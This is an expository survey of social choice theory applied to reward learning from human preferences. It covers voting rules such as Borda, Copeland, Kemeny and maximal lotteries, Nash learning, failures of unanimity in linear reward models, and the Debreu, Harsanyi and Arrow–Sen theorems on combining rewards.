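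Borda is the scoring rule that suits pairwise data, because a response earns one point for each pairwise judgment it wins. The ranking from a pooled Bradley–Terry reward is therefore preserved when sources are merged, as noted in the last section, if all sources face the same mix of comparisons. It also satisfies participation and is unaffected by unconcerned sources, provided that a source indifferent between x and y also treats them alike against other responses. These guarantees cover only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them.

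When sources judge different pairs, only a weaker guarantee holds. If two datasets lead to exactly the same rewards, the combined dataset does too, because the combined loss is the sum of the two losses and the same rewards minimise both. This guarantee doesn't cover sources A and B in the last section, which agreed on the ranking but not on the rewards.

### Rules that follow the majority

Borda can reject a Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other response by majority. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one can't satisfy merging consistency for winners. An example with nine annotators is enough to show why.

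Suppose six annotators form a balanced cycle: two rank y, x, z; two rank x, z, y; and two rank z, y, x. The rule must select at least one response, so suppose x is among its winners. The same argument works for y or z with the names changed. In a second group, two annotators rank x, y, z and one ranks y, x, z, so x is the Condorcet winner. Merging consistency then requires x to be a winner among all nine annotators. But y beats both x and z by 5–4 in the combined group, so y is the Condorcet winner and the rule must choose it alone. According to Brandl and Brandt, this conflict can't arise with three responses and fewer than nine annotators.

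Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict by returning rankings. The number of judgments a ranking agrees with in the union is the sum of the numbers in the two groups, so a ranking that is best for both groups is best for the union. In the example above, the first group's best rankings are the three in the cycle, and the second group's is x, y, z. The groups share no best ranking, so merging consistency for rankings doesn't apply. Kemeny can therefore put y first for all nine, which means its winner still fails the test.

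Young and Levenglick also proved that Kemeny's is the only rule for rankings that treats responses alike, satisfies merging consistency and meets a Condorcet condition, as *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) states. The Condorcet condition is that if a majority prefers x to y, the rule never places y immediately above x, and if the two tie, swapping them when they are adjacent gives an equally good ranking. The proof again divides the space of counts into convex regions, one for each ranking. When two rankings differ only by a swap of adjacent responses, the Condorcet condition requires the boundary between their regions to lie where those two responses tie. Those boundaries determine Kemeny's score. However, finding the best ranking under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for long lists of responses.

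#### When joining backfires

Moulin proved in 1988 that single-winner rules that always choose the Condorcet winner also violate participation when there are at least four responses. His proof uses each response's worst defeat, the largest margin by which it loses to another response.

Suppose q beats p by a larger margin than that of q's worst defeat, yet the rule picks p. Now add annotators who rank p first and q second, more of them than the margin of q's worst defeat but fewer than q's margin over p. Their favourite was already winning before they joined, so participation requires p to keep winning. But q now beats every other response, so the rule has to pick q. This is a contradiction, so the rule could not have picked p.

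Now take 15 annotators with these rankings:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 3 | a, d, c, b |
| 5 | d, b, c, a |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

The worst defeat of a is by 3, and a beats d by 5, so d can't win. The worst defeat of d is by 5, and d beats both b and c by 7, so they can't win either. Therefore a wins.

Four more annotators rank the responses c, a, b, d. Now c beats a by 7, which is more than c's worst defeat of 5, so a is ruled out. Similarly, b beats c by 5, which is more than b's worst defeat of 3, so c is ruled out. The winner must be b or d, and the four new annotators rank both below a, which would have won without them.

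The theorem applies to Copeland's rule and to the top response in Kemeny's ranking, however ties are broken. It shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

#### Majority labels

Copeland's rule is the one that developers are most likely to use without meaning to, since fitting a reward to majority-vote labels produces its ranking. Ge and colleagues prove with an example that this ranking doesn't survive merging. It has seven responses, a to g, and two groups of five and three sources. These are the contests that decide first place:

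| | Five sources | Three sources | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1–4 | 2–1 | 3–5 |
| a against each of c to g | a wins | a wins | a wins |
| b against each of c, d and e | b wins | b wins | b wins |
| b against f | 2–3 | 3–0 | 5–3 |
| b against g | 2–3 | 3–0 | 5–3 |
| Contests won by a | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Contests won by b | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Both groups rank a first and b second, and they agree on the rest of the order if ties are broken alphabetically. But the union of the two groups ranks b first.

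The reversal happens because a majority vote ignores the size of each win. Among the five sources, b narrowly lost to f and g, and among the three it beat both unanimously. Within the group of three, those unanimous wins counted no more than narrow ones would have, but they were large enough to outweigh the narrow losses when the groups were combined. A developer who fitted a separate reward to each group would see a ranked first in both, but b ranked first in a reward fitted to all the data.

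*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites a result by Conitzer and Sandholm that a rule which fails merging consistency can't be the maximum-likelihood estimate under any model in which sources vote independently around a true answer. Log-likelihoods add, so an answer that is most likely given each of two groups of sources is also most likely given both together. Copeland's ranking fails merging consistency, so it isn't the most likely truth under any such model. This counts against the justification developers often give for majority labels, that they remove noise, though majority labels may still help for other reasons.

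### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The nine-annotator argument relied on treating a tie as a set of winners. The balanced cycle had x, y and z as joint winners, so its winners overlapped with those of the group that chose x. A rule that returns probabilities can assign one third to each response in the cycle. This differs from assigning probability 1 to x, so merging consistency doesn't apply.

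Maximal lotteries use this. A lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq is at least zero for every lottery q, where M is the table of margins and pᵀMq is the expected margin of a draw from p over a draw from q. Such a lottery always exists, because it is the optimal strategy in a two-player game in which each player picks a response and the payoff is the margin between them. Linear programming finds it efficiently, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes. Maximal lotteries satisfy merging consistency because if pᵀM₁q and pᵀM₂q are both at least zero for every q, so is their sum.

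Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both merging consistency and composition consistency, which governs how a rule treats variants of a response. Suppose a and b would each get half the probability, and b has a variant b′ that every source ranks next to it. Then a must keep its half, and b and b′ must split the other half in the same proportions as if they were the only two responses. If b would get two-thirds in that contest, the final probabilities are one-half for a, one-third for b and one-sixth for b′. No rule that returns a set of winners can satisfy both properties.

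The theorem also has technical premises. The set of acceptable lotteries must be convex, and it must rarely contain more than one lottery. Small changes in the electorate must not cause abrupt changes in the result. If the only source prefers x to y, the rule must not choose y with certainty. The supply of possible responses must also be unlimited, which suits language models well. Brandl and Brandt show that the unlimited supply is necessary, and they extend the theorem to finite numbers of voters.

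Merging and composition consistency follow from basic linear algebra. It is harder to show that no other rule has both. Brandl and colleagues first prove that with two responses the rule has to follow the majority. They then suppose that, with more responses, it sometimes returns a lottery that isn't maximal. Merging consistency then implies that the rule mixes several responses equally throughout a region of electorates. The region includes electorates with a Condorcet winner, where the rule must also allow that winner alone. Multiple answers would then be common, which contradicts the premise that they are rare.

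#### What joining does to a lottery

Participation holds in a limited sense. Let p be the lottery before a source joins, p′ the lottery afterwards and m the source's own margins. Since both lotteries are maximal,

pᵀMp′ ≥ 0 and p′ᵀ(M + m)p ≥ 0

Swapping two lotteries flips the sign of the margin, so p′ᵀMp is at most zero, and p′ᵀmp must be at least zero. This means that, under the newcomer's ranking, a draw from the new lottery beats a draw from the old one at least as often as it loses. The same argument with two different weights shows that the response to weight is monotonic.

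Despite this guarantee, joining can lower an annotator's expected value. Suppose nine annotators split evenly between the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, so each response has a probability of a third. If a tenth joins with the ranking x, y, z, the probabilities become 40 per cent for x, 20 for y and 40 for z. The probability of z, the toxic mixture, has risen from 33 to 40 per cent even though the newcomer ranked it last. The guarantee still holds because, by the newcomer's ranking, a draw from the new lottery is better than a draw from the old one as often as it is worse. But if the newcomer values x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, their expected value drops from 0.63 to 0.58.

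#### From lotteries to trained models

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. The developer trains a model of preferences between pairs of responses instead of a reward model, then looks for the policy whose lowest chance of being preferred, across all rival policies, is as high as possible. Halpern and colleagues explain that for one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the result is exactly the maximal lottery. With open-ended text, developers approximate it by training the policy against earlier versions of itself.

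Merging consistency still holds under the usual KL penalty. If the same policy is the best reply to itself under two groups' preference rates, it is also the best reply to itself under any average of those rates. But the average must use the same group weights for every pair of responses. If the groups judged different pairs, the pooled preference model weights the groups differently from pair to pair, just as a pooled reward does. A developer could avoid this by training a preference model for each source and averaging their probabilities. With the penalty, the policy no longer puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner when there is one, because every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability.

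Nash learning also has a better worst case than ordinary reward learning. Halpern and colleagues compare the best achievable average reward with the average reward a method achieves, assuming that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness of η (a larger η means more decisive choices). For large η and one comparison per annotator, every method can fall short by a factor of about η/2. Nash learning does no worse than this, while ordinary reward learning can fall short by a factor of at least η.

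The main drawback is that there is no reward, so there are no reward gaps to inspect and no trade-off rate to hold fixed when a source is removed. Strength of preference matters only through its effect on the margins. With two responses and no penalty, the response preferred by a 51 per cent majority gets all the probability, so a small change in the sources can move all of it to the other response. The table at the start of this section shows a similar jump, from 43 to 100 per cent for x, caused by annotators who were indifferent between x and y.

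Protection against copies is also fragile. It holds when every source ranks the variants next to each other, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are. Even exact copies can change the results of the other rules. If the first seven annotators saw four interchangeable versions of y instead of one, Kemeny's rule would move x from last place to first, and Copeland's rule would break the tie between x and z in favor of x.

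### Which rules satisfy which properties

The Borda column below assumes that every source judges the same mix of comparisons. For Copeland and Kemeny, the participation and weight entries concern the winner when there are at least four responses. The maximal lotteries column covers the version without a KL penalty, and its participation and weight entries use the pairwise sense defined above. The dash marks a property that doesn't apply because a lottery isn't a ranking.

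| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merging consistency for rankings | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Merging consistency for winners or lotteries | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of unconcerned sources | Yes | No | No | No |
| Participation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Monotonic response to weight | Yes | No | No | Yes |
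| Invariance to splitting a source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal equals never included | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No | No |
| Picks the Condorcet winner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by exact copies of a response | No | No | No | Yes |

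## When the reward model is too restricted to fit every source

The link between pooled fits and the Borda count assumed that a reward model can give each response any score. In a real reward model, the scores depend on shared parameters, so comparisons from one source can change the rewards for pairs that source never judged.

A reward model that scores answers only by their length is an extreme case. The helpfulness source prefers the long drain answer x to the short answer y 80 per cent of the time, so the fit puts x ahead by 1.39. A new source that judges only answers about the weather then supplies the same number of comparisons, with the same difference in length, and prefers the shorter answer 80 per cent of the time. The model has only one weight on length to fit both sets of comparisons, and the best fit is zero, so x and y now tie. With a separate score for each response, the weather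 comparisons would not have affected the drain answers. A second feature that recorded length only on how-to questions would also have prevented this. Real reward models have many more features, but two sources can still interfere whenever their comparisons involve some of the same ones.

### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues study the problem in a model they call linear social choice. Each response has a known list of d numbers, its features f, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

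r = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ_d f_d

Every source also ranks responses by a weighted sum of features, using its own weights. The developer fits only the reward model's weights θ. In practice, this means freezing a language model, using its internal representation of a prompt and response as the features, and training a single final layer on top.

A restricted reward model can't produce every ranking of responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight reverses it, so the model can't produce the other four of the six possible rankings. If the features are in general position (no accidental alignments), d features are enough to produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses. With more responses than that, most rankings are impossible.

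With unrestricted scores, a Bradley–Terry fit to everybody's rankings respects unanimity, as the Borda count does. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear fit can violate unanimity. Their theorem covers any convex loss that never decreases as the error grows and can fall below its value at a reward gap of zero, including the Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses. The same fits can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that the model can represent.

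### How a fit reverses a unanimous preference

The proof uses six responses and two types of annotator. The numbers below come from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). The two features can be thought of as length and clarity. Type one, 60 per cent of annotators, values both features equally. Type two, the other 40 per cent, only wants shorter answers.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Value to type one | Value to type two |
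|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Everybody prefers c′ to c, because it is slightly shorter and slightly clearer.

When only a, b and c are compared, type one ranks them a, b, c and type two ranks them c, b, a, so each pair splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are evenly spaced, at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Length is evenly spaced too, so a weight of 0.27 on length and zero on clarity reproduces these rewards exactly, and no other weights do.

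If we add a copy of each response with exactly the same features, every comparison between two different originals appears four times. Comparing a response with its own copy adds a constant to the loss, so the best weights don't change.

The last step is to move the copies to the positions in the table. The loss changes smoothly, so for small enough moves the best weights stay close to where they were. Here they become about 0.26 on length and 0.02 on clarity. Response c′ loses more reward for being shorter than it gains for being clearer, so it scores below c. The loss penalises this mistake, but c and c′ are so similar that correcting it would barely reduce the loss on that comparison, and the weights needed to correct it would fit the other comparisons worse.

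The original proof mistakenly makes the gain in clarity smaller than the loss in length, so type one would prefer c. Rawat notes that the gain has to be larger for these annotators. Giving type one a larger weight on clarity also fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds.

In the example, if the developer fits a reward to either type alone, c′ ranks above c, since some set of weights agrees with all of that type's judgments. Adding the other type reverses this shared preference, and removing either type restores it. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the reversal occurs because disagreement limits how large the weights can grow. When all the sources agree, larger weights keep reducing the loss until even the closest pairs are in the right order. When they disagree, large weights increase the loss on disputed pairs, so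 the weights stay limited and mostly fit comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

Rawat simulated noisy judgments of the six responses, using between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair and 30 runs at each size. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed the unanimous preference more often as the data grew, and did so in every run with 2,000 comparisons per pair. The fit converges on the wrong order as data is added, though random variation in small samples sometimes produces the right one.

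The harm in this example is tiny. With the noise removed, c scores about 0.002 higher than c′, so at β = 1 the trained policy would produce c′ about 0.2 per cent less often than c if the two started out equally likely. The theorem shows that agreement among the sources doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will agree with them, but the proof relies on nearly identical responses and doesn't show that large reversals are common.

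### Majority labels and richer models

Fitting the reward to majority labels instead fixes only one of the two failures. Ge and colleagues prove that this method satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but that every linear rule using only the direction of each majority, including this one, violates unanimity.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses nine responses, one of which beats each of the others by majority. That response's features lie in the middle of the others' features, so no weighted sum can put it first, and the rule has to rank another response above it. The majorities don't show whether any annotator prefers that other response to the middle one. For each response the rule could choose, Ge and colleagues construct five annotators who produce the same majorities but unanimously prefer the middle response to the chosen one.

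Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of the parameters is suitably bounded. In both cases, two types of annotator in a ratio of two to one are enough to cause the failure.

The proofs use features for which exactly one function in the class (or, for the networks, in the region that matters) gives the best possible rewards for the main responses. They also include a near-copy that everybody prefers to the original but that this function scores lower. The model fits the main responses perfectly, but this leaves it no freedom to score the near-copy differently.

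These constructions use more responses as the model grows. The polynomial version needs 4 responses at degree one, 8 at degree two and 112 at degree ten. The network version uses 27 responses at width two and 1,683 at width ten. Any fixed model of these kinds fails on some dataset, but a developer with a fixed dataset can avoid the failure by using a large enough model.

### Changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy also show how a linear reward trained with its usual loss can satisfy unanimity. The difference between two responses' features is a vector, with a direction and a length. If every source judges comparisons whose difference vectors all have the same length and are spread uniformly over all directions, the fitted reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared.

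With such data, a source's loss depends only on the size of θ and the angle between θ and the source's weights. Suppose all sources prefer some direction but θ points away from it. The developer can turn θ towards that direction, without changing its size, so that its angle to every source's weights shrinks. This lowers every source's loss, so the original θ wasn't the best fit.

The guarantee doesn't depend on which sources are present, as long as at least two have different weights. A developer could therefore add or remove sources without losing it, provided that each new source also judges the full range of comparisons, unlike a safety team that sees only risky answers.

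A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each comparison before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is harder because it may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet have a bound on how many comparisons would be enough. They also prove that unanimity can still fail if the directions are uniform but the lengths vary.

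Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If two groups have different weights, this property requires the reward to switch completely from one group's weights to the other's when the majority changes. A developer who reweights sources gradually would probably prefer the reward to change gradually too.

### Leximax Copeland

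Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule, leximax Copeland subject to unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top down:

1. List every pair on which all sources agree. The final ranking must respect all of these preferences.
2. Consider the responses in order of their Copeland scores, which count majority wins. Put first the highest-scoring response that some set of weights can rank first while respecting the list.
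3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

Each check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, so a developer could estimate these from samples instead of collecting complete rankings.

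The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if a majority of sources do, and moving the winner up in a source's ranking never makes it lose. In Rawat's simulation, it never reversed the unanimous pair, and with at least 100 comparisons per pair it returned the majority's ranking in every run. However, both methods put response a first once they had enough data, so the rule did not give type two, which likes a least, a better top response.

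Leximax Copeland, however, violates merging consistency. The seven-response example in the last section, in which Copeland ranked a above b in both groups but b above a in their union, also applies here. Ge and colleagues give each response its own feature, which makes every ranking available, so leximax Copeland returns the ordinary Copeland ranking.

Switching to another rule doesn't easily recover both properties. Linear Kemeny, which is Kemeny's rule restricted to the rankings that a weighted sum can produce, still satisfies merging consistency. But Ge and colleagues construct a case in which six sources all prefer response 1 to response 2, yet the rule ranks 2 above 1. The features force the rule to reverse one of seven small groups of responses. Reversing the pair 1 and 2 adds six disagreements with the sources, while reversing any other group adds a net twelve.

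They then require linear Kemeny to respect unanimous preferences, which makes it violate merging consistency. Three more sources yield the same ranking on their own as the original six, but one of them ranks 2 above 1. The preference for 1 is therefore no longer unanimous in the combined group, so the requirement no longer applies and the rule ranks 2 above 1, even though eight of the nine sources prefer 1. Leximax Copeland is similarly sensitive, since a single dissenter can remove a constraint that every other source supports.

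### When no linear reward respects every agreement

Leximax Copeland also assumes that some set of weights respects all the unanimous preferences. This is true if every source ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, but real people may not rank them that way. If no such weights exist, the rule can't fill even the first place, so it returns nothing.

*Axiom Satisfiability* avoids this by adding a correction to each response's reward. It looks for the smallest total correction that makes all the unanimous preferences hold, along with as many majority preferences as cycles allow. If the total is zero, a linear reward can satisfy these preferences without corrections. A linear reward may still be able to satisfy them if the total is positive, because the method also requires a minimum gap between rewards, which may be too large for the permitted weights.

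The corrections apply only to responses in the dataset, so a developer can't use them to score new ones. A further version therefore adds a penalty for pairs that the weighted sum would get wrong without the corrections, and the developer deploys only the weights.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They used 500 such rankings at a time and 768 features. The linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the other majority preferences, while their method reversed 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. This suggests that violations of unanimity occur in real data and that most are avoidable. But the researchers counted errors on the same preferences they had used for fitting, and their method minimises a close stand-in for that count, so the comparison doesn't show which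 reward would rank new responses better.

### Networks that learn their features

All these results assume fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that unanimity can also fail for deep networks and transformers of any fixed size, but they too assume a frozen representation underneath. Developers often train the whole network, which can change the features. In the six-response example, moving c′ very slightly in the feature space would put it above c. Whether a network can do this depends on how independently it can represent two similar texts, which the theorems don't cover.

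Sources can also affect each other through learned features. Training on a new source's comparisons changes the features that the network uses for every source's responses, so removing the source later means undoing changes to the features as well as to the final weights.

Better features don't eliminate disagreement either. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove that a reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, which knows every pooled preference rate, by the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss arises when the features don't distinguish between responses that people judge differently. The agreement cost arises when the preference rates that remain visible through the features conflict, so no single reward can reproduce them.

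Their example is a two-to-one cycle of three responses, like the one in the section on pooling. The best reward for this cycle is constant. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the visible preferences are all 50–50 and a constant reward fits them perfectly, so the whole shortfall is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the cycle becomes visible and the embedding loss is zero, so the same shortfall is agreement cost.

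Dong and colleagues measured embedding loss and agreement cost on joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, using two pretrained text encoders. As the number of features grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, which they describe as a trade-off. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects limited data or a limited scoring function, because an unrestricted scoring function could ignore extra features, so adding them couldn't raise the lowest achievable loss. They also prove that training the features and the reward together isn't guaranteed to reduce either embedding loss or agreement cost from one round to the next.

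## Adding rewards together and the problem of a common scale

Fitting a separate reward to each source avoids most of the interference described so far, but the developer still has to combine the rewards, usually by adding them with weights. Two theorems from economics give conditions under which a sum is the right choice. However, adding rewards makes sense only if they share a unit, and rewards learned from comparisons don't have one.

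### From independence to a sum

The first theorem comes from the economist Gérard Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*. Applied to rewards, it has four premises:

- The combined ranking depends only on the rewards that the sources give, and it is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change in the rewards can't reverse a clear preference.
- If some sources rate two responses equally, it makes no difference whether they rate both high or both low.
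- At least three sources matter.

The combined ranking therefore orders responses by the total g₁(r₁) + g₂(r₂) + … + gₙ(rₙ), where rᵢ is the reward from source i and gᵢ is some function of it. *The Separability Theorems* explains that any other set of functions whose sum gives the same ranking is an increasing linear transformation of this one.

The third premise is independence of unconcerned sources for a fixed set of sources. Scoring each response by its lowest reward violates it. In the drain case, x gets 1.39 from the helpfulness source and −0.69 from the brevity source, while y gets zero from both, so y ranks higher. If a third source gives both responses −3, they tie. If it gives both +3, y ranks higher again.

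With only two sources, the third premise is redundant, because when one source is indifferent, a strong form of unanimity already requires following the other. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, therefore usually apply the premise to groups of three or more.

Debreu's theorem allows the functions to be curved. One family that Blackorby and Bossert discuss includes the score −(e^(−r₁) + e^(−r₂) + …), which penalises low rewards more than it credits high ones. With the three drain sources, x scores −3.25 and y scores −3, so y wins even though x has the higher plain sum. But this result depends on where the developer sets the zero point of the helpfulness reward. Subtracting 1 from every helpfulness reward leaves the Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged, but x then scores −3.68 and y scores −4.72, so x wins.

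A rule for comparing two responses that ignores where each source sets its zero can use only the gap between the responses' rewards from each source. If the rule is also transitive and continuous, it must be a weighted sum. Transitivity allows preferences to be chained, so if two sets of gaps each favour the first response, their sum does too. The sets of gaps that favour the first response therefore fill one side of a flat boundary, whose slope gives the weights.

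*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) uses a related theorem to characterise rewards for a planner whose decisions alter what people want. Unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives, equal treatment of everyone and an invariance condition together imply that the planner's reward must rank options by the unweighted sum. The invariance condition allows each person's scale to have a different zero but requires all the scales to have the same unit. For learned rewards, the developer would have to establish that the unit is the same.

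### From expected utility to a sum

The second theorem, which John Harsanyi proved in 1955, concerns probability distributions over outcomes. This suits language models, since a policy is a distribution over responses. The theorem assumes that each source ranks distributions by the average of some utility, and that the combined ranking does the same with a utility of its own. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that if every source is indifferent between two distributions, the combined ranking is too. Under these assumptions, the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the sources' utilities, plus a constant.

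The proof is short when there are finitely many responses. By Pareto indifference, the combined average depends only on the list of the sources' averages. Mixing two distributions half and half gives the midpoint of their lists and the midpoint of their combined averages. The function from lists to combined averages therefore takes midpoints to midpoints, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

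Pareto indifference alone permits negative weights, so the developer needs a stronger form of unanimity to make them positive.

The second premise is harmless here, because training already judges a policy by its average reward. The first is open to more serious doubt, because a source's Bradley–Terry reward comes from comparisons between single responses, and its averages may not reflect how the source ranks distributions of responses. The helpfulness source gave x, z and y rewards of 1.39, 1.10 and 0. If these were utilities in Harsanyi's sense, the source would be indifferent between always getting z and getting x 79 per cent of the time and y otherwise, a choice the annotators were never asked about.

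### Keeping the weights when a source joins

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed set of sources. It gives three weights for helpfulness, brevity and safety, and two for helpfulness and brevity alone, but its premises don't connect the two sets of weights. A developer could satisfy every premise both times by weighting all three sources equally, then giving brevity three times the weight of helpfulness once safety is removed. With these weights, x scores 0.69 higher than y in the drain case when safety is included and 0.69 lower when it is removed.

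To connect the two sets of weights, the developer has to require independence of unconcerned sources both within a fixed set of sources and when a source joins or leaves.

Suppose the weights of helpfulness and brevity are w_h and w_b with safety present, and v_h and v_b without it. Take two policies that safety rates equally, and let the first lead by h on helpfulness and trail by b on brevity. The two sums rank the policies the same way only if

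w_h × h − w_b × b and v_h × h − v_b × b

have the same sign. If w_b/w_h were 1 and v_b/v_h were 3, a pair with h = 2 and b = 1 would give +1 and −1. In general, whenever the two ratios differ, a pair with h/b between them produces a contradiction. So the ratios must be equal.

The same argument applies to more sources and also implies that the ratios are consistent with each other. If helpfulness counts twice as much as brevity, and brevity three times as much as safety, then helpfulness must count six times as much as safety in every set that contains both. One list of weights therefore works for every set of sources, up to a common factor that acts like a change in β.

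This derivation needs enough variety among the responses. With only x, y and z, policies with equal safety reward differ only in how they split probability between x and y, and on that pair h is always twice b. Any brevity weight below twice the helpfulness weight ranks x first, so the weights could change considerably without anyone noticing. Adding a fourth response whose rewards lie outside the plane through the other three is enough to fix the ratio, because policies can mix the four in any proportions.

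Dividing the weights by their total passes this test, but giving each category a fixed share of the weight does not. Suppose a developer gives half the weight to helpfulness and splits the other half equally between brevity and safety. If safety is removed, brevity gets the whole half, which doubles its weight relative to helpfulness. Even a rule that passes the test doesn't determine what weight a new source should get.

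### What a weighted sum cannot express

The developer may want something other than a weighted sum, such as lexicographic aggregation, which maximises safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties, or worst-case aggregation, which maximises the lowest of the sources' average rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents that act over many steps and receive Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. They consider objectives that rank policies using the average total each policy earns from each of several reward sources. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the sources' rewards also does.

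A single reward can't always reproduce the worst-case rule's ranking of policies. Suppose response a gives two sources 1 and 0, and response b gives them 0 and 1. A policy that always produces the same response gives the worse-off source an average of 0. Choosing between a and b with equal probability gives both sources an average of a half, so the worst-case rule prefers this mixture to either response alone. But a single reward gives the mixture an average between its averages for a and b, so it can't rank the mixture above both.

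The lexicographic rule fails because its trade-off rate is infinite. No gain in helpfulness can offset a loss of safety, however small. In a sum that gives safety a weight of 1,000 and helpfulness a weight of 1, a gain of 1 in helpfulness outweighs a loss of 0.0005 in safety.

Some ways of combining rewards reduce to a single reward only in degenerate cases. Worst-case aggregation does so only if one source has the lowest average reward under every policy. Lexicographic aggregation does not if two of the rewards each distinguish between some policies and rank the policies in orders that are neither identical nor exactly opposite. Skalse and Abate find that maximising one reward subject to a minimum level of another also can't be reduced to a single reward, unless the two rewards agree completely or the threshold makes no difference.

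Their standard is demanding because the reward has to rank *all* policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists, provided that policy is deterministic and doesn't depend on the past. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

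A developer can still score each response by its lowest reward, which is an ordinary reward but a different objective from the worst-case average. This score is zero for a, b and every mixture of them, so alternating between them does not raise it. Optimising the worst-case average requires a specialised algorithm that keeps the sources' averages separate during training.

### Rewards measured in units of noise

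If the developer combines the rewards in a weighted sum, the weights are meaningful only once the rewards have units. A Bradley–Terry fit measures each reward in units of the noise in its source's comparisons.

If v(x) is how much a source values x and s is how consistently it judges, the chance that it picks x over y is σ(s × (v(x) − v(y))). The fit recovers only the product of s and the difference in value, and no amount of data from that source can separate the two.

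Suppose two sources care equally about the choice between x and y but disagree about which is better. The careful source picks its favourite 95 per cent of the time, while the hurried one does so 70 per cent of the time. Their reward gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, so in a sum with equal weights the careful source counts about three and a half times as much.

Now suppose the developer replaces the hurried source with a language model that has the same preferences but chooses accordingly 99.9 per cent of the time. The gap rises from 0.85 to 6.91. This source's influence has grown eightfold, although the weights and preferences are the same. Giving the original source better guidelines or more time would have a similar but smaller effect.

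If the source is a group, its gap also depends on how far its members disagree, which pooled verdicts don't distinguish from hesitation.

People often hesitate because they find two responses almost equally good, so within a single source a larger reward gap usually indicates a stronger preference. People may also judge more consistently when they care more. But comparing gaps between sources requires knowing how much of the difference in consistency comes from how much people care, and the preference data don't contain that information.

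### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that combining rankings instead of rewards does not remove the need for a common unit. Suppose a rule turns any set of rankings of at least three options into one ranking. If it respects both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be a dictatorship, in which one source's strict preferences always prevail.

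In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to annotators in RLHF. He concludes that no voting rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions and recommends that developers disclose which rule they use. But reward models output numbers, not only rankings, so the theorem might not apply to them.

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds when sources give numbers instead of rankings, if each source's zero and unit are arbitrary and the rule has to give the same answer whichever ones the developer picks.

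Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the ranking of x and y can depend only on the two rewards each source gives them. Say the helpfulness source gives them 1.39 and 0. Multiplying both by about 31 and adding 7 turns them into 50 and 7, and a similar change of scale can produce any other two numbers in the same order. The rule has to treat all such pairs alike, so it can use only which number is larger. Each source therefore contributes only a ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies.

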